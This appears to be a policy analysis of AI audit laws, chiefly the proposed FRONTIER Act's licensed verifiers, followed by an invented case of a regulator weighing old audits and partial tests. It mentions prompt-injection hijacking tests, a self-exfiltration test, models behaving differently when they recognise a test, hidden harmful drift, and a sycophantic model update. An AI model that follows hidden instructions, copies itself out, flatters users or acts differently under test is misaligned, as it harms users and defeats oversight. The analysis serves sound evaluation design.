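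A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally. The bill's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a very hard question to give a private organisation. Biologists may be able to estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge what benefits, such as new medicines, would justify a given chance of a mass-casualty attack.

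| | Illinois audit | Audit under California's AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Required from 2028 | Auditor rules apply from 2029, but no duty to have an audit | Proposed | Proposed |
| Frequency | Yearly | Not set | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Must the report disclose limits on the auditor's work? | Not expressly | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
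| Who gets the full report? | The developer | The audited company | The developer and the Under Secretary | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

The IVO must deliver its report to the developer and the government at the same time. This is a good rule, because the developer can't negotiate over the wording before the government sees it. The report must describe its scope, the period it covers, its methods and any limits on access. The developer then has 14 days to give the IVO a written plan for correcting any faults, and the IVO has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The IVO can approve actions that the developer "intends to take", so it may give a favourable opinion before the developer has corrected the faults.

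An IVO can hire specialists for part of the work, such as one firm for computer security and another for biology. As in a group audit, the IVO remains fully responsible for the whole assessment, and its subcontractors must meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan explaining its tests and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. IVOs could still differ in how demanding they are, and since developers would choose which one to hire, the strictest might get little business. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer had failed to act. This penalty is severe, but it could come late, because safeguards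 against rare catastrophes can be inadequate for years before anyone finds out.

### Seven days to withdraw a finding

Under the bill, the IVO may conclude between its six-monthly reports that new information, new abilities or material changes to a model make its earlier approval "no longer valid". It then has seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The same deadline applies if the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the government has become untrue.

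Suppose Larkfield is a very large developer, and its IVO approved Larkfield 4's safeguards in January.

1. On 3 March Larkfield connects the model to scientific software.
2. On 20 March, after a subcontractor's tests, the IVO concludes that the January finding no longer holds.
3. By 27 March it must report this. If it thinks the danger is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion.
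4. If the report arrives on 27 March, Larkfield must send the IVO its planned response by 3 April, and the IVO must give its opinion of the plan by 10 April.
5. By 17 April Larkfield must send both to the Under Secretary.

Larkfield can keep selling the model throughout, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order. Even so, no other AI rule covered here has such a short deadline for withdrawing a finding. The EU's Code of Practice, by comparison, gives a developer six months to replace a reference model that has lost its status.

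The main weakness is that the seven days start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, and an IVO can't reach one about the scientific software if it doesn't know about it. The bill gives IVOs access to information on request, but its section on IVOs does not require developers to report changes unasked. Developers do have to publish a report when they release a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The scientific software would probably count. Further training might not, unless it made Larkfield 4 a new model or the Under Secretary's detailed criteria covered it. The simplest fix would be to require developers to tell their IVO about every change to a model's weights, tools or safeguards.

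The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding, to check that a developer has made its corrections, or to follow up a significant change or serious incident. The bill does not require the original IVO to do this work, so the Under Secretary could have a second IVO repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. This would copy one of the most useful parts of the Gujarat reform.

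### Can victims sue the IVO?

If a catastrophic risk materialises, the bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over models it assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations can't be guilty of it. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied.

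Some protection for evaluators is reasonable. A nonprofit with 50 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find insurance against one. Without immunity, the most careful evaluators might decline the work or write reports with too many caveats to be useful. This clause gives the developer no immunity, so victims could still sue the developer.

But the bill grants more immunity than it needs to. A careless but honest IVO would risk only its licence, because the penalties in the section on IVOs apply to developers. A cap on damages for gross negligence would protect evaluators from ruin and still give them a financial reason to be careful. If Congress keeps the immunity as it is, the Under Secretary will have to recheck more of the IVOs' work.

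### How much can Congress hand to a private body?

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices, because a government commission had authority over the producers and could approve, reject or change what they proposed.

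The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, among others. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the companies' payments. Critics said the FCC was automatically approving the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, because the company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions itself.

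Private enforcement has caused more legal trouble. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against a private horse-racing authority's power to enforce its rules because the FTC did not supervise enforcement closely enough. Two other appeals courts upheld the same scheme. The Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of its FCC decision.

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs look fairly safe under these rulings. The government licenses them and approves their methods. They recommend corrections and refer violations, but only the federal or state attorneys general can sue for penalties. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether to suspend a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the suspension, and could then go to court.

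The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A rule that developers must follow all of their IVO's recommendations would invite a legal challenge, because a private body would be issuing binding orders. It would be much safer for the Under Secretary to review each recommendation and issue the order. Congress could also help by deciding more of the policy itself, leaving IVOs less discretion over which benefits justify which risks.

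Illinois and California would face fewer delegation problems. The federal limit on delegating legislative power applies to Congress, although states have their own versions. Also, neither state lets an auditor's opinion settle a developer's legal position.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on 23 July. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

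The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

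Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a Democrat, is drafting a bill on AI testing and auditing that would leave room for stricter state laws. Under a competing draft from Anthropic, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers periodically, and report imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

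### Is the audit profession ready?

Supporters of these laws think a good audit profession can't develop until rules are in place. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, backed California's two bills as complementary parts of a durable framework. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. AVERI has an obvious interest in the subject, but the argument is plausible, because few people will spend years learning to audit AI developers if nobody has to hire them.

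BSA, a trade group for software companies, made the opposite case against SB 813 in August. It argued that official IVOs could favour particular methods before the science has matured, and that lawmakers should first decide where independent verification is needed. BSA's members would rather not pay for audits, but BSA is right that the methods are immature. Its objection is stronger against a mandatory scheme than against SB 813, under which hiring an IVO is voluntary and the agency must revise its criteria as practices improve.

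MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Representative Josh Gottheimer's view that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. He is probably right about biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where a tester may need classified information to recognise a dangerous answer. But government capacity is also limited, and his bill would let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline, so an overworked agency could let models through unexamined.

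The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Its sponsors seem to have worried about a shortage of IVOs, because the duty to hire one starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the market was growing and whether IVOs were really independent. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027:

- The rules on licensing IVOs would be due by 28 August 2027.
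- The first compliance audits would start by about March 2028.
- If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO on 1 January 2028, very large developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one.

A slow office could delay the adequacy assessments indefinitely by not licensing anyone. In its first six months, the office would also have to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the criteria for substantial modifications, while recruiting people who could earn far more at the companies they would regulate.

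Even simple supervision costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, even though that version involved no model testing. An office that had to judge IVOs' methods, read their reports and repeat some of their tests would need much more. Congress should settle that office's budget before it relies on the IVOs.

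## How would a regulator weigh an old audit and a partial test in practice?

Suppose it is now June, six months after the regulator looked at Larkfield 4. Larkfield has updated the model six times and wants to release the latest version, Larkfield 4.5, on 1 July. The regulator can delay the release. The company is still invented, and so are all the numbers about it. Larkfield offers three documents:

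- A security audit that an outside firm finished on 15 December. The auditors found that departing employees lose their access the same day, that copying the model's weights takes two people's approval, and that the model resisted hijacking through instructions hidden in documents.
- A June test by a nonprofit evaluator, which tried to get help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and got nothing serious.
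- Larkfield's own June evaluation, which covers those two areas plus mass manipulation and loss of control, and rates all four risks as low.

Before weighing any of this, the regulator should check that the nonprofit tested the model Larkfield plans to sell. It can't confirm this from public documents alone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers get the same model the company's evaluations describe.

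The regulator's staff therefore inspect Larkfield's servers. The weights match the ones the nonprofit tested, but Larkfield adjusted its cyber filter four days after the test ended. The biological test used a version without filters, so the adjustment affects only the cyber result.

### How much risk can the regulator leave?

Financial auditors decide how much testing to do with a formula called the audit risk model:

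audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines inherent risk as how prone an item in the accounts is to a serious error, leaving aside the company's controls. It defines control risk as the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk as the risk that the auditor's own work misses it too.

The regulator might estimate a 20 per cent chance that six updates have left the model able to give serious help with biological weapons. It thinks Larkfield's own checks would miss such a defect half the time, and that the nonprofit's test would miss 30 per cent of those that get past Larkfield. Multiplying 20, 50 and 30 per cent gives an audit risk of 3 per cent.

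The formula is most useful when the regulator starts with the audit risk it will accept and works out how much outside testing can miss. If it will accept a risk of only 1 per cent for biological weapons, testing can miss no more than 10 per cent of the remaining defects, so the nonprofit's test is not enough by itself. For cyberattacks, the regulator makes the same estimates but accepts a risk of 5 per cent, so one test is enough.

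These results are only as accurate as the estimates. If the inherent risk were 40 per cent, the audit risk would double to 6 per cent and the cyber test would fall short too. PCAOB's *AS 2315* warns that the formula leaves out some factors that may be relevant. It also shows that a planned test may be unnecessary when the other risks are low enough. An AI regulator shouldn't skip a biological weapons test on that basis, because it would be replacing the test with a guess about how good Larkfield's controls are.

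### Does Larkfield's own result count as a second pass?

The 3 per cent is the chance that a defect exists and everyone misses it. The regulator also wants to know how likely a defect is now that the model has passed.

If 1,000 updated models have passed their developers' checks and 100 of them have a serious defect, the nonprofit's test catches 70 of those and misses 30. If it never fails a sound model, 930 models pass, and 30 of them, or 3.2 per cent, are defective. An independent second test that also catches 70 per cent would find 21 of the 30, leaving nine defective models among 909, or 1.0 per cent. The two tests together miss 9 per cent of the defective models, which brings the audit risk to 0.9 per cent, just within the regulator's limit.

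Larkfield argues that its own evaluation is that second test. But its staff used the nonprofit's questions and the same AI model to grade the answers. If the two tests would miss exactly the same defects, the chance of a defect stays at 3.2 per cent after the second test.

Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for the share of defects that both tests miss. If each test misses a share *p* of defects, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, that share is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

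The regulator could look to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) for a realistic correlation. In that study, nine AI models judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges.

| Correlation between misses | Defects both tests miss | Chance of a defect after two passes |
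|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 0.39 | 17% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 30% | 3.2% |

Kohli's models were not used to look for dangerous abilities, so the middle row is only an illustration. The top row is probably too optimistic for any real pair of tests, because two teams with nothing in common can still miss the same difficult cases. The regulator's best option is to hire biologists who write their own questions and grade the answers themselves.

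An attacker makes all these figures worse. The 70 per cent catch rate is an average over many possible defects, but an attacker can concentrate on the kinds that tests tend to miss, especially if the evaluators have published their methods.

### Six months and six updates

The December auditors tried to hijack the model 1,000 times and failed every time. Larkfield wants to carry that result forward.

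Suppose each of the six updates had an independent 5 per cent chance of materially changing how the model responds to hidden instructions. The chance that none of them did is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. That leaves a roughly one-in-four chance that the finding is out of date, which is too high for a regulator to accept when a new test is fairly cheap.

The 5 per cent is a guess, and it may be too low for major updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An update in April 2025 made the model noticeably more likely to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but the company began withdrawing it within days. One bad update in five would be a rate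 of 20 per cent, although a single case can't establish a rate. At 20 per cent, the chance of no material change after six updates would be only 26 per cent.

The updates may also interact. OpenAI's early assessment was that several adjustments that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Six minor updates to Larkfield 4 could similarly add up to a material change.

An attacker can also retry old attacks after every update, and one may work if just a single update weakened the model. Even if none did, someone may have invented a better attack since December.

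The regulator could perhaps give the old attempts partial credit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated such credit for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, which assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones.

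Larkfield can't simply claim the same credit, because its model changed while the car's software stayed the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that old evidence counts in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. The regulator has no good reason to be confident about hijacking, so it should ask for a full retest.

The audit's other two findings don't depend on the model's behaviour. The regulator can carry forward the finding about departing employees if Larkfield's records show no relevant change. The two-person rule protects against theft of the weights, one of the most serious risks, so it needs a current test. An official can test it in an afternoon by trying to copy a dummy file with only one approval.

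### What 300 clean trials leave open

Nobody outside Larkfield has tested loss of control. Larkfield's staff gave the model 300 tasks, drawn at random from customers' real work, and it took no unauthorised action in any of them.

The regulator can judge how much this proves by asking what failure rate would make such a clean record unlikely. If the model failed in 1 per cent of tasks, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials is a quick way to estimate this bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication.

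If customers give the model a million tasks, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 unauthorised actions. That is the upper bound from the record at this level of confidence, and the true number could be zero. Larkfield would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to ten.

Even the 1 per cent bound depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks represent what customers will ask for, and the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may not.
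- The trials are independent, so one cause does not decide many results at once.
- Whoever grades the trials notices every failure.
- Larkfield chose the number of trials in advance and reported all of them. If it ran ten batches of 300 and reported only a clean one, a model with a 1 per cent failure rate would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around part of the last problem. Its method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers can check the bound after every trial and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the result. They still need tasks that resemble real use, or that differ from it in a known way.

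Attackers most directly violate the assumption that the test tasks are representative. Suppose one request in 100,000 makes the model misbehave. Three hundred random trials would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a request, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. The 1 per cent bound therefore applies only to ordinary customers.

Larkfield also tested whether the model could copy itself to an outside server. Staff divided the job into four stages and gave the model ten attempts at each stage from a prepared starting point. It failed all forty attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how far a record like this supports 97.5 per cent confidence that the model has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole job.

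The record is good enough for 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only ten if the model keeps its progress. An agent that works for days and saves its files would probably keep much of its progress. The calculation also assumes that the model never does better at any stage in real use than in the test, and the test cannot check that.

Larkfield reports "no change" in manipulation since the last version it assessed. It tested the model only with step-by-step reasoning switched on and did not work out how large a change the test could have missed.

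*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why both omissions matter. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on they looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan tested only one model and induced the change deliberately, but testing both settings is an easy precaution.

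### Deciding item by item

On 15 June the regulator makes these decisions. Where it orders a retest, the expiry date applies to the new result.

| Claim | Decision | Evidence for the decision | Expires | Events that reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing staff lose access the same day | Carry forward | Logs show no change in procedure, and a sample of leavers matches the access records | 15 December | Reorganisation, new data centre or break-in |
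| Copying the weights takes two approvals | Accept after a spot check | An official could not copy a dummy file with one approval | 15 September | New servers, or a more dangerous model on the same ones |
| The model resists hijacking | Retest | Six updates since the test, and possibly better attacks | 15 September | A successful hijack, or any change to the weights or agent software |
| No serious help with cyberattacks | Accept after spot checks | Audit risk of 3% against a limit of 5%, and 60 repeated tests with the new filter found no failures | 15 September | A new jailbreak, better agent software or another filter change |
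| No serious help with biological weapons | Retest with a different team | Audit risk of 3% against a limit of 1%, and Larkfield's test shared the nonprofit's questions and grader | 15 September | Further training or new scientific tools |
| No change in manipulation | Retest by outsiders | No test with reasoning off, and no stated margin of error | 15 September | A change to the weights or reasoning settings, or signs of a real campaign |
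| Low risk from loss of control | Refuse | Too few trials, and no outside test | Nothing to expire | An outside test with access to logs of real use |

The 60 repeated cyber tests follow an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard, in which an auditor who finds no faults in 60 items can reasonably conclude that the fault rate is below 5 per cent. Testing 60 items would reveal whether the filter had become much worse, but not slightly worse. The regulator accepts this limit because Larkfield made only a small adjustment. The regulator would have ordered a full retest if any of the 60 had failed.

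The regulator could refuse the loss-of-control claim and still let Larkfield sell the model if the retests go well, provided a person approves each consequential action. That requirement would apply until an outside team has tested the model without it.

The expiry dates are judgments. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance and security once or twice a year, checking after events such as a new release, and monitoring the fastest-changing behaviour continuously. They acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification. For Larkfield, three months seems a reasonable limit for findings about behaviour, provided each monthly update also triggers a quick comparison with the version tested.

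The regulator should list in its decision the events that would reopen it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any claim of reliability name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that require reassessment. Otherwise, the discovery of a flaw may not trigger a reassessment. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports that a product with a security certification did not have to be recertified when researchers found a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library it contained.

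### Which mistake costs more?

Auditors worry mainly about accepting something they should have rejected. As AUASB explains, the opposite mistake usually leads only to extra work. For an AI regulator, though, extra work occupies some of the few people who can do these tests, and it may keep customers on an older model with weaker safeguards.

Suppose the second biological test costs $500,000 and the delay costs Larkfield another $1.5 million. After the nonprofit's pass, there is a 3.2 per cent chance of a defect, and an independent team would catch 70 per cent of such defects. The $2 million buys about a 2.3 per cent chance of finding a serious defect that everyone else missed. If such a defect had a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack before anyone noticed it, the test would pay for itself if the attack would cost more than about $9 billion, which an epidemic could easily do. But the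 test would find nothing new if the second team missed the same defects as the first.

For the finding about departing employees, by contrast, a new security audit may not be worth its cost. Suppose the audit would cost $400,000, and there is a 2 per cent chance that Larkfield has a problem that its records don't show, which would cost $5 million. The expected loss from relying on the old finding is then $100,000, a quarter of the cost of a new audit.

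Automated checks are often cheap enough that the regulator needn't deliberate for long. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of having an AI system look for flaws in a 500-task benchmark at $200 to $400. Running audits costs more. The experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used about $160,000 of AI services.

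For these comparisons, the regulator should use its best estimates instead of 95 per cent upper bounds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire when used in a later decision. If the regulator had considered every failure rate equally likely before Larkfield's 300 clean trials, its average estimate afterwards would be about 0.33 per cent, or around 3,300 failures in a million tasks. That is a third of the number the upper bound gives. Multiplying several bounds makes the exaggeration worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. The regulator should still use an upper bound to check whether a risk could exceed a fixed limit.

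The best estimates can be badly wrong too. If the inherent biological risk were 2 per cent instead of 20, the second test would be worth the money only if an attack would cost more than about $95 billion. The regulator might still order the test, since a severe epidemic could cost more than that. But it should publish its estimates so that Larkfield and others can challenge them.
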